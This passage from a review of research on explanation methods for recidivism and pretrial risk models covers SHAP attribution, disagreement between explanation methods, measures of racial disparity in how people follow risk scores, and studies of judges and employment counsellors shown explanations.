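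A third candidate is a local attribution, which divides a single prediction among the features. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. If the weight on age is −0.05 per year and the average age is 31, age contributes +0.5 to a 21-year-old's score and nothing to a 31-year-old's. Age could therefore be the most important feature for one defendant and the least important for the other, even though its weight is the same for both. People who name their top three features "in this task" are summarising many defendants, so the fair comparison is with each feature's average absolute attribution over the defendants they saw.

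SHAP also needs a rule for estimating what the model would have predicted without a given feature. One version replaces the feature with values drawn from the whole population, and another uses values from people who resemble the defendant in the features already known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that these versions can contradict each other when features are correlated, and recommends the population version as the default for models built from decision trees. If a model does not use race, the population version gives race an importance of exactly zero, because changing a defendant's race never changes the prediction. The other version can give race some importance, because race helps predict a defendant's number of prior arrests. The choice of version, which is a software setting, can therefore affect whether a participant who names race agrees with the model.

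### How far explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods conflict in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they often saw conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Twenty-four thought you could not compare raw importance values from different methods. The data scientists instead checked whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

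The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four look at the top *k* features and give the share that appear in both explanations, the share that appear in both with the same rank, the share that appear in both with the same sign, and the share that appear in both with the same rank and sign. The other two are Spearman's rho and the share of feature pairs in the same order, which equals (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties.

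Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models trained on data from 4,937 COMPAS defendants. The models used seven features, including age, race and sex, to predict whether the commercial tool had rated a defendant high or low risk. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite order than identical order for the same prediction. However, some pairs agreed consistently, and disagreement was similar or milder for a logistic regression, a linear model like the one in the 2021 experiment.

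The methods looked more alike on the overlap of their top five features and on the order of pairs than they did on rho. But with only seven features, chance alone produces high values on the first two measures. Two random sets of five features share at least three, and on average they share 71% of the five. Random orderings agree on half of all pairs on average, while their rho averages zero, so the three numbers cannot be compared directly.

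Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used explanation methods before. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. A researcher who compares human rankings with those from one explanation method has the same problem, and choosing a different method can change the result.

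Even a single method can give different orders for models trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. For pairs of measurements with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, the SHAP order flipped 28% to 48% of the time. Prior arrests and prior convictions are also related, though probably less closely. If they swapped neighbouring places in the invented example, rho would change by only about 0.04 for a group that otherwise matched the model. But retraining the model could reverse their order and so undermine a claim that people wrongly ranked convictions above arrests.

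### Self-reports and fitted weights

What people treat as important is no easier to measure. Psychologists have long doubted that people know what drives their choices, but a recent series of studies is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

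The average correlation between reported and fitted weights (not their ranks) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Some participants had used only one attribute, which made a correlation close to 1 easy to reach. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were more accurate about their own weights than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their reasons from those choices.

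We should be careful about extending this result to recidivism, because people may well hide how much weight they give to race, whereas they have little reason to hide a preference for large kitchens.

Fitting weights to decisions avoids the need for honest answers. If *p* is the probability that a participant predicts a violation, researchers can estimate

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × prior arrests + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × race + …,

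with race coded as 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones. A positive *b*₃ means that participants predict a violation more often for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with an otherwise identical profile. The sign is a large advantage over rankings and top-three lists, which cannot distinguish harshness from leniency.

The method needs many decisions from each person or group. Morris and colleagues had 100 per person. Participants in the 2021 experiment made only 20 each, too few to estimate seven weights reliably for an individual, but the 216 people in each condition together made 4,320 predictions, enough to estimate weights for the group. Here too, correlated features in real records make it hard to separate the weight people give race from the weight they give prior arrests. Researchers can avoid this by using invented profiles in which the features vary independently.

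Participants who see the model's prediction may copy it and so take on the model's weights, in which case *b*₃ would partly describe the model. To avoid this, researchers can fit the weights to decisions that people make once the model's help is removed, as Bauer and colleagues did with borrowers. Some people also use a shortcut instead of adding up weighted features. Across the studies by Morris and colleagues, only 40% of participants added them up.

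### Where people look

Correlating human and model attention became established in research on images. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed crowdworkers a blurred picture and a question, such as how many players were visible, and asked them to sharpen the parts they needed to answer it by rubbing them with the mouse. The researchers divided each picture into 196 squares and ranked the squares separately by how much people sharpened them and by how much attention weight a model gave them. Because many squares tied, the researchers added tiny random numbers to break the ties and averaged the results of three runs.

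The model closest to people had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with them, compared with 0.62 between one person and another. A general-purpose map of where people tend to look, made without using the question, scored 0.50, mainly because both people's attention and the map concentrate on the centre of a picture. A map that simply gave the centre the most weight scored 0.46. After Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated positively with the centre, the general-purpose map's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's to 0.11.

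In recidivism prediction, criminal history could inflate the rank correlation (rho) between what people and models treat as important. Most people rank prior arrests and convictions highly whether or not they see an explanation, and so do most models. A high rho may therefore mean only that both use the obvious features.

Agreement between people also limits how closely a model can be expected to match them, and that limit can be low. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the gaze of 49 people who described 200 photographs. In one of two tasks, the average rank correlation between two people was only 0.27, so the best model's correlation with people, 0.24, was 89% of the human level. Yet that model spread its attention almost evenly over the picture, and people concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 squares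 out of 196. Rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so a model with nearly even attention can still rank the squares much as people do. Similarly, two people can both rank race third when one gives it 2% of the total weight and the other gives it 20%.

Researchers who use gaze data also have to choose a measure. Zhao and colleagues report several measures for readers of the sentence "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry". "Mesmerizing" ranks first on all of them. "Achieves" ranks second by the number of times readers looked at each word, but by the length of their first look it ranks fourth and "poetry" ranks second. The rank correlation between these two orderings of the seven words is 0.86, even though both come from the same readers.

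The closest current work to recidivism is a field study of British crime analysts, *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). It tested a tool that estimates which sexual offences the same person committed. Six analysts at the National Crime Agency worked through real cases in 16 sessions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the tool's screen. The screen listed the 20 crimes most likely to be linked to a given offence. Five coloured cells beside each crime showed how much each feature contributed to its score: similarity of the offender's behaviour, closeness in place, closeness in date, difference in time of day, and difference in the victims' ages.

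Analysts looked at all five features, but mostly at geographic closeness and behavioural similarity, which were also among the largest contributors to the model's scores. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the tool shows analysts factors that fit the way they check a possible link. This is plausible, but the display gave larger contributions a deeper colour, which one analyst said drew attention to key information. Analysts were also already more familiar with these two features. The gaze data alone cannot show whether analysts focused on them because of the model, the colours or their training.

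The analysts looked most at the case number, which was not a feature but which they needed to look up the crime in other databases. A long look at a field is therefore weak evidence that it influenced a decision. The eye tracker also missed whatever the analysts read on other screens. Mouse records show that in 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened a separate table of offenders' behaviour, which did not depend on the model, at least ten times. The researchers reported shares of fixations, not a rank correlation. A rank correlation would have been of little use because, with five features, only a perfect match is significant at the 5% level.

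A close match between people and an explanation is also not always desirable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, adjusted explanations of image models to look more like human attention. The adjusted explanations became more faithful for models that locate objects but less faithful for models that classify images, meaning that the highlighted regions had less to do with the classification model's output. An explanation of a recidivism model could likewise agree with people's beliefs about crime because someone had designed it to be convincing.

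### Reporting the shift in each protected attribute

Rank correlation can stay high when a single feature changes rank, so it helps to report that feature's movement as well. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from 12 features in census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then rounded people's ages before giving them to the same model. In the coarsest version, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. The median rank correlation between the SHAP orderings before and after rounding was 0.979, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. Yet age moved by at least one place for 80% of the 120 people examined. With 12 features, rho is still 0.979 when one feature moves past two others.

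Patel also reran the explanation software on unchanged data, because both methods in the experiment involve random sampling. The median correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to predictions for altered copies of a case. A correlation of 0.95 between two sets of LIME rankings would therefore be no reason to think that anything had changed.

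The same approach can be applied to people's rankings of features in recidivism prediction:

1. Ask participants to rank all the features, with separate questions for their own predictions and for the model's. Then randomly assign them to no AI, predictions alone, static explanations or interactive explanations, and ask again afterwards.
2. Choose the reference orderings in advance. Use the model's scaled weights to test what people learned about the model, and correlations with the outcome to test whether they are right about the data.
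3. Calculate rho for each participant and average it within each group. Beside it, report the average rho between pairs of participants and the rho between the weights of the original model and a retrained one.
4. For age, race and sex separately, report how many places the feature moved on average in each group, with a margin of error based on the number of participants.
5. Fit weights to the participants' decisions and report the weight on each protected attribute with its sign.

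Suppose that in the invented example, group A saw only predictions, group B also saw interactive explanations, and group C also saw static ones. Compared with group A, rho falls from 0.93 to 0.39 in both other groups, but their rankings shifted differently. Race is four places higher in group B than in group A and no higher in group C, while age is two places higher in group B and one place higher in group C. Comparing group C with the model would not have shown the change in age's rank, because both rank age the same.

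The coefficient is still useful once the shift is known. This model ranks race sixth, so group B's answers moved away from the model's ranking when race rose to second. Learning the model's weights therefore cannot explain the rise. If the model had ranked race second, the same rise would have brought group B's answers closer to the model's ranking, and learning would be a reasonable explanation.

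## Static explanations and racial bias in pretrial risk prediction

Two experiments on pretrial risk prediction gave some participants a plain risk score and others the same score with a static explanation, then compared their estimates for Black and white defendants. Unlike the 2021 experiment on interactive explanations, they measured whether people's predictions became more unequal. In both experiments, participants who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the score. The racial differences are harder to interpret. In the earlier experiment, participants on average raised the model's scores for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. In the later one, they lowered the scores more for Black defendants than for white ones.

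### Influence disparity and deviation disparity

Both experiments used two measures that Green and Chen developed. One is the influence disparity, which is the average influence of the score for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants. Influence is how far people move from the unaided estimate towards the score. Green and Chen calculate the disparity separately for scores above and below the unaided estimate, because following a higher score hurts the defendant and following a lower one helps.

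The other measure is the deviation disparity, which can be calculated without unaided estimates. A deviation is a participant's estimate minus the model's score, and the disparity is the average deviation for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants. A positive value means participants raised scores more, or lowered them less, for Black defendants.

| Invented example | First pair: Black | First pair: white | Second pair: Black | Second pair: white |
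|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate without the score | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Model's score | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Average estimate with the score | 36% | 33% | 52% | 34% |
| Influence | 6/10 = 0.6 | 3/10 = 0.3 | 12/20 = 0.6 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Deviation | −4 points | −7 points | −8 points | −6 points |

In the first pair, the influence disparity is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the deviation disparity is −4 − (−7) = 3 percentage points, so both measures indicate harsher treatment of the Black defendant. In the second pair, the influence disparity is also positive, at 0.2, but the deviation disparity is −8 − (−6) = −2 points. The high score influenced participants more for the Black defendant, but their final answers were further below it. Researchers could describe the same answers as biased in either direction, depending on which measure they use.

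A negative deviation disparity also does not necessarily mean that showing the score helped Black defendants. In the second pair, the model's scores are 20 points apart and participants' estimates are 18 points apart, so participants narrowed the model's racial gap. But people who saw no score gave estimates only 10 points apart, so showing the score widened the gap in estimates by 8 points.

Influence becomes erratic when the score is close to the unaided estimate. If the unaided estimate is 34% and the score is 40%, a participant who answers 60% has an influence of 26/6, or 4.3. Green and Chen reduced but did not eliminate this problem by dropping cases in which the two numbers were less than 5 points apart.

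### Risk scores without explanations

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen recruited crowdworkers in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 554. Each person read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to violate the terms of release. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw the model's score. The researchers graded each estimate as 1 minus the squared error. For a defendant who complied, an estimate of 0% gets 1, 50% gets 0.75, and 100% gets 0.

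The average grade was 0.756 without the model's score and 0.786 with it. The model's own grade was 0.807, so people who saw the score would have done better on average by copying it. Seeing the score also reduced their false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, and closed about 39% of the gap between their rate and the model's for both Black and white defendants. But among people who saw the score, the false positive rate was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

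Participants matched the model's score equally often for both groups, in 40.8% of predictions. When they departed from it, the direction differed by race:

| Estimate compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Equal | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants were 36.4% more likely to raise the score for a Black defendant than for a white one (30.0/22.0 = 1.364), and 21.5% less likely to lower it. On average, they went 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants, a deviation disparity of 2.6 points. Scores above the unaided estimate had an influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Scores below it had almost the same influence for both groups (0.61 and 0.60).

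Race was no longer significantly associated with the deviations once Green and Chen accounted for the rest of the defendant's profile, so the deviations do not show that participants reacted to race itself. Participants raised scores for defendants who were younger, faced a violent charge, had more prior arrests and convictions, or had missed court before. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average. The model had already used those records, so participants were in effect counting them twice. However, race remained significantly associated with the influence of higher scores, alongside prior convictions and violent charges.

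An explanation might prevent double counting. Someone who can see that a man's four prior arrests have already raised his risk score has less reason to raise it again because of them.

### Adding a list of features to the score

Green and Chen tested this idea in a March 2019 experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. The pretrial part had 1,156 participants, who each judged 40 defendants from a sample of 300. Of these participants, 191 saw no score, 200 saw the plain score, and 174 saw the score with an explanation. The explanation listed each feature that raised or lowered the log-odds of a violation by at least 0.1, which changes the odds by about 10%.

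The other three conditions changed the procedure. In one, the answer form already had the model's score filled in. In another, participants gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the score. In the third, they learned after each prediction whether the defendant had violated the terms of release.

| Condition | Average grade | Influence disparity for higher scores | Deviation disparity |
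|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| Score with feature list | Between 0.751 and 0.782 | Between 0.07 and 0.38, not significant | Between 0.6 and 4.1 points, significant |
| Own estimate first, then score | 0.782 | 0.07 | 0.6 points |
| Score with feedback on outcomes | 0.751 | 0.38 | 4.1 points |
| Model alone | 0.803 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

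The table gives ranges for the feature list because Green and Chen plot the exact values and state the extremes across conditions in the text. The list did not significantly change accuracy compared with the plain score. People who saw it were more accurate than people without a score and less accurate than the model.

With the plain score, the influence of higher scores was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a large and significant difference. With the list, the difference was still positive but no longer significant. This does not show that the list removed the bias, because the disparity was at least as large as the significant disparity of 0.07 among people who first gave their own estimate. The 0.07 disparity was probably significant because Green and Chen compared each person in that condition with their own first answer, which is much less noisy than comparing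 them with other people.

The deviation disparity, which does not depend on an unaided estimate, remained highly significant with the list. Participants still predicted higher risk than the model for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The list did not eliminate the pattern Green and Chen had hoped it would address, whatever its effect on double counting. They do not report a direct test of whether the disparity differed from that with the plain score.

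The list also did not help people judge when to rely on the score. In the pretrial task, participants followed the score less closely when it was more accurate, whether or not they saw a list. In a parallel task about loans, people with the list followed the score more closely when it was more accurate, so the result may depend on the subject matter. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, describe the danger as "an empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions bring in a model to correct people's judgement and then rely on the same people to correct the model.

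Asking participants for an estimate before showing them the score reduced racial disparity more than explaining the score did. It cut the deviation disparity by about three quarters compared with showing the plain score. But Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed the same data and found that 36% of the first estimates were more accurate than the model's, and that in 32% of those cases the participant made the estimate worse after seeing the score.

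In a new experiment with the same 300 defendants, Noti and Chen trained a second model to show the score only when it was likely to improve on the participant's first estimate. The average grade was 0.781 with this selective advice and 0.770 when participants always saw the score after their own estimate. Selective advice therefore improved accuracy, but the experiment did not compare it with explanations.

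### Detention decisions

In both experiments on static explanations, participants estimated risk but made no detention decisions. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment included detention decisions but had no explanation condition, so it shows only the effect a score can have without an explanation.

In the pretrial part, with 1,040 participants, the score lowered the average detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Participants' risk estimates could explain part of this, since they fell more for white defendants (from 38.4% to 35.7%) than for Black defendants (from 41.7% to 40.7%). To separate the causes, the researchers simulated what would have happened if participants had updated their estimates but weighed risk as before. They report that the change in how participants weighed risk increased the disparity by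 1.9 points. This change lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 points at an estimated risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. It helped Black defendants less because their estimated risk was higher on average.

Laypeople's reactions may not carry over to courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment with judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool, for either sex or across racial groups.

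### Feature lists and counterfactuals

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared several kinds of static explanation using Green and Chen's measures. They trained a model on the COMPAS data with six features: age, prior convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, offence type and charge degree. After they excluded inattentive and incomplete responses, 559 crowdworkers remained, each of whom had rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10.

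The experiment had six conditions. Some participants saw only the profile, and others saw the profile with the plain score. Participants in two other conditions saw feature lists based on SHAP attributions. The complete list showed the features that raised or lowered the score, in order of importance. The selective list showed only the strongest feature in each direction.

The last two conditions used counterfactual explanations from a program called DiCE. Participants saw three altered versions of the defendant that would have reversed the model's classification. For a 24-year-old man with a high score, one version might be the same man at 45 and another the same man with no prior convictions. If the score was 5 or below, the examples showed changes that would have made the defendant high-risk. The "diverse" examples could change any of the six features, while the "selective" ones could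 change only age, prior convictions and charge degree.

Ibrahim and colleagues report accuracy as a gain, which is the share of the distance between unaided people and the model that participants covered:

gain = (participants' grade − unaided grade) / (model's grade − unaided grade).

A gain of 0 means the score did not help, and a gain of 1 means participants did as well as the model.

| Help shown with the profile | Average grade | Gain |
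|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Complete feature list | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective feature list | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The model's grade was 0.80. All four explanation groups did better than people who saw no score, but none did significantly better than people who saw the score without an explanation, and all four gains were smaller than that group's. Participants rated most of the explanations between moderately and very useful, but those who found them more useful were no more accurate.

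*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) suggests that such results occur because most explanations describe how a model reached its answer instead of helping a person decide. A list of factors can show that two prior convictions raised a man's score without giving any further evidence about whether he will reoffend. Explanations may also simply make advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations.

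When the model had wrongly marked a defendant as high-risk or low-risk, people who saw diverse counterfactuals made better predictions than people who saw only the score. Their overall accuracy was no higher, however, so they probably did worse when the model was right. They may have trusted the score less in general instead of learning to spot its mistakes.

### Racial differences with and without explanations

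Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant influence disparity, whether the score was above or below the unaided estimate. In every condition with a score, however, participants adjusted the scores further down for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.15 points on the 10-point scale with the plain score and larger with each kind of explanation, reaching 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. In percentage terms, the deviation disparity was −1.5 points with the plain score and as large as −5.9 with an explanation, compared with +2.3 for the plain score in March 2019.

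This is some evidence against the worry that explanations make people harsher towards Black defendants. However, the reported significance tests show a racial gap in deviations, but not that explanations made it significantly larger. The deviations also leave out people without any score, so they cannot show whether Black defendants were better off with the tool.

No explanation significantly reduced the gap between participants' false positive rates for Black and white defendants, compared with the plain score. This is compatible with the change in deviations, because participants could lower many scores without preventing many false positives. If a rating above 5 counts as a prediction of reoffending, lowering a Black defendant's score from 9 to 7 changes the deviation by two points but leaves him classified as high-risk, while lowering it from 6 to 5 changes the classification. The deviation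 also includes people who did reoffend, whom the false positive rate excludes.

Explanations might instead help people recognise an unfair model. The researchers asked participants to rate the model's fairness and compared the ratings with the racial gap in its false positive rates on the 30 defendants each participant had seen. They included only the 72% of participants for whom the model's false positive rate was at least as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Only participants shown the complete feature list rated the model as less fair when the gap was larger.

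That result is encouraging but fragile. Five of the six conditions included a score, and five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one positive result even if none of the displays helps. The six conditions averaged about 93 people each before the restriction. Participants were also not told who had reoffended, so they could not have seen the false positive rates directly. They may have noticed other patterns, such as which defendants got high scores and long lists of reasons for them.

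Moreover, people with the complete list did not act on their judgement. No group relied less on the score when it was less fair. Participants relied more on it when it was more accurate, but this also happened with the plain score. The list seems to have helped people recognise unfairness at most, without helping them correct for it.

### Why the deviations point in opposite directions

The scores alone, without explanations, already produced deviations in opposite directions, so some other difference between the experiments must have caused their results to conflict.

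Ibrahim and colleagues favour greater awareness of algorithmic bias as the explanation. They suggest that activism and research in the preceding years had taught people to expect models to be unfair to Black defendants. One participant assumed the model would contain racism and wrote, "I tended to downgrade its risk scores of African-American subjects". By contrast, nobody in Green and Chen's 2018 experiment described adjusting predictions to account for racial bias in arrests.

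This explanation is plausible given the change of period, but there is little direct evidence for it. Only a few participants in the later study raised such concerns, and they did so in response to an optional question that fewer than half answered. Others may have had the same concerns without writing them down. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring distrust of algorithms before the task and checking whether it predicts larger reductions for Black defendants.

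Differences between groups of crowdworkers may also matter. Noti and Chen followed the March 2019 procedure with the same 300 defendants, but participants who saw no risk score averaged a grade of 0.719, compared with 0.750 in the original study. If unaided accuracy can change this much on the same cases, we should be cautious about comparing small racial gaps across experiments.

The wording of the task could also have produced some of the reversal. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (2023) trained its model on ProPublica's two-year outcomes, according to its data files. But it asked participants how likely the defendant was to commit another crime "before trial", which is usually a much shorter period. Participants who took the question literally should have estimated a lower risk than the model did for almost every defendant.

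Such a participant could create a racial gap in deviations without considering race. If the average score is 6 for Black defendants and 4 for white ones, and the participant lowers every score by a fifth, the average reduction is 1.2 points for Black defendants and 0.8 for white ones, a deviation disparity of −0.4. Green and Chen's question matched the outcome their model predicted, so their participants had no such reason to lower the scores. Awareness of bias may still have played a part, but the deviations alone do not establish that it did.

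Finally, the choice of measure exaggerates the disagreement. With explanations, neither experiment found a significant influence disparity for scores above the unaided estimate. The results clearly conflict on deviations, but the 2018 regression suggests that participants deviated in response to criminal records and age, not directly to race. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report a similar breakdown. Their participants may have corrected for race, or they may have added less weight to features on which Black and white defendants differ.

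### Explanations of models that do not use race

There is little evidence that static explanations reduce racial bias, but the evidence also does not show that they reinforce it. A central part of the concern about reinforcement remains untested because both models left out race and sex, so race could not appear in a feature list as a reason for a score or be changed in a counterfactual. The interactive display in the 2021 experiment explained a model that did use race, and it let people change that input.

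Participants still read each defendant's race in the profile, and the explanations could show proxies for race, such as prior arrests. The experiments did not vary whether the explanations included such proxies, so they cannot show the effect of including them.

Leaving race out of an explanation also does not convince everyone that the model ignores race. Ibrahim and colleagues' tutorial told participants which parts of the profile the model used, but one participant still thought that in some cases "the only difference was race, yet the risk factor was judged quite differently". The model did not use race, so this participant had probably overlooked another feature or compared scores from memory. People can thus suspect racial bias for the wrong reason, even when a model's use of proxies for race is a better reason for suspicion.

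Age is the protected attribute that these explanations could display, and some participants said that seeing it affected them. One had kept forgetting to consider age until it appeared in the explanation. Another lowered the estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which, according to a counterfactual, the score would have been lower. These reports are more informative than a list of important features because they describe both greater attention to age and a change in predictions. Yet some people who saw selective counterfactuals objected to the emphasis on age, even though participants in every condition often named age as important.

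An emphasis on age can also affect racial disparity because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants. If an explanation leads people to raise their risk estimates for young defendants when the model has already accounted for age, the increase will fall more often on Black defendants. Neither Green and Chen nor Ibrahim and colleagues report whether explanations changed the difference between predictions for younger and older defendants, although their data would allow the comparison.

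## Judges and employment counsellors who were shown explanations

The crowdworkers in most of these experiments had no training in assessing defendants and no responsibility for what happened to the defendants. Judges and caseworkers have training and responsibility, so an explanation might distract them less. But they may hold firmer beliefs, and the property professionals studied by Bauer and colleagues were influenced more by an explanation that agreed with a belief they held confidently than by one that contradicted it.

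Two studies tested explanations on professionals who assess risk in their work. Judges ignored the explanations once they understood them. Employment counsellors became less accurate, mainly when the explanation listed a feature they and the model disagreed about.

### Eight judges and the Public Safety Assessment

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight sitting judges from two American states. The judges had 3 to 26.5 years of experience, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. Local officials decide which release conditions go with each combination of the tool's scores. In the study, the resulting recommendations ran from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

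The judges thought aloud over Zoom while making release decisions about fictional defendants based on real cases from a county in Iowa. For each defendant, they first saw the charge, demographic details, risk factors and the tool's recommendation, and made a decision. They then saw a counterfactual explanation and could revise that decision. Judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

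To create the explanations, the researchers changed one of the tool's nine risk factors at a time and kept every change that would have altered the recommendation. One sample defendant was at least 23 years old and had a recommendation of D, which meant release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. His explanation listed four changes:

| Hypothetical change | New recommendation |
|---|---|
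| One recent failure to appear instead of two | B: one phone contact a month |
| No earlier sentence to incarceration | C: one face-to-face meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | F: no release |

### Hypothetical changes mistaken for facts

All eight judges at first mistook the changes for new facts about the defendant and updated their decisions to match. One saw a version with a single missed court date instead of two and asked whether that was now the man's record. Several could not understand how the same screen could list some changes that made the recommendation stricter and others that made it more lenient. When the explanation mentioned another pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was, although the tool treats all pending charges alike.

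Yacoby and colleagues warn that this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a prior conviction that exists only in the explanation, which would probably violate the defendant's right to due process. A judge could make the same mistake about age and treat the sample defendant as a 21-year-old.

The judges stopped considering the changes once the researchers made clear that these were hypothetical. One said that "if he's the same person he was to begin with", the decision to release him would stand. Another kept the original decision and added, "I'd just even be more firmly convinced I was right." This is only one remark, but it suggests that an explanation can raise a judge's confidence without changing the decision.

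After the first four judges reacted this way, the researchers explained to the other four what the hypothetical changes meant and how a judge might use them. For example, a judge who thought being just under 23 should not count for much could discount the stricter recommendation for that age group. All four could then describe what the display meant, but when they reached the cases, they still mistook the changes for facts, and they ignored the changes after being corrected.

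### What the judges said about their role

The judges saw their job as deciding about the defendant in front of them, not about a hypothetical one. Yacoby and colleagues think legal training explains this. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what would have happened if the defendant's past had been different.

The researchers mention employment discrimination cases, which can depend on whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of another race or gender. So judges already know the kind of question that users can ask with the race menu in the 2021 experiment, and might find a counterfactual about race easier to use than one about missed court dates. The researchers could not test this, because race is not among the tool's risk factors.

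When judges explained their decisions, they talked mostly about the charge and the defendant's record. One said pending charges, missed court dates and violent offences mattered most. Another looked for a victim and for signs of violence. Even this focus can lead to errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that examined real bail decisions. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious.

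Several judges said they paid little attention to the tool. But one of them followed it when its recommendation was at either extreme, and another when it was close to the judge's own view. A third believed that officials had asked judges to follow it. Judges may want to play down a tool that threatens their professional standing, so their accounts of what influenced them may be incomplete. In an earlier bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

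One judge objected when the tool gave a defendant with no criminal history a score of 2 instead of 1 for new criminal activity. The defendant was 20 or younger, and Yacoby and colleagues think his age had probably raised the score, since younger defendants are more likely to be arrested again. The judge did not seem to realise that age was involved, and had reasoned from the record without treating youth as a sign of danger. An explanation of the score would have answered the objection, but only by drawing the judge's attention to the defendant's age.

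Only one judge described when a counterfactual might matter. If a single change moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would question the calculations behind it but also worry that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". Learning that a model is unstable could therefore make a judge harsher. The same judge could also imagine using a counterfactual to decide what to ask about at a hearing. For instance, if the recommendation depended on old missed court dates, the judge could find out whether the defendant had since turned his life around.

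### Age and race in the judges' study

Age was the only protected attribute that could appear in these explanations, and the tool divided it into three bands: 20 or younger, 21 or 22, and 23 or older. None of the judges' quoted reactions to the counterfactuals focuses on age. Explanations are unlikely to reinforce a bias if judges ignore them, but a study of eight judges thinking aloud about invented cases cannot rule out an effect in court.

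The study included the materials for a better test of racial bias. According to an appendix to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, each survey included two defendants who were identical except for race and name. The researchers separated the two in the sequence and chose names that people were likely to associate with each defendant's race. They report no comparison of decisions about these pairs, and eight judges could have provided at most eight pairs, far too few to measure a racial gap. With several hundred judges, half of whom saw explanations, the same design could test whether explanations change how judges treat Black and white defendants.

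### Employment counsellors and long-term unemployment

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied explanations in everyday use at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor must assess their risk of long-term unemployment, meaning a year or more out of work involuntarily. The researchers provided a model that estimated each person's probability of long-term unemployment and rated the risk as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own.

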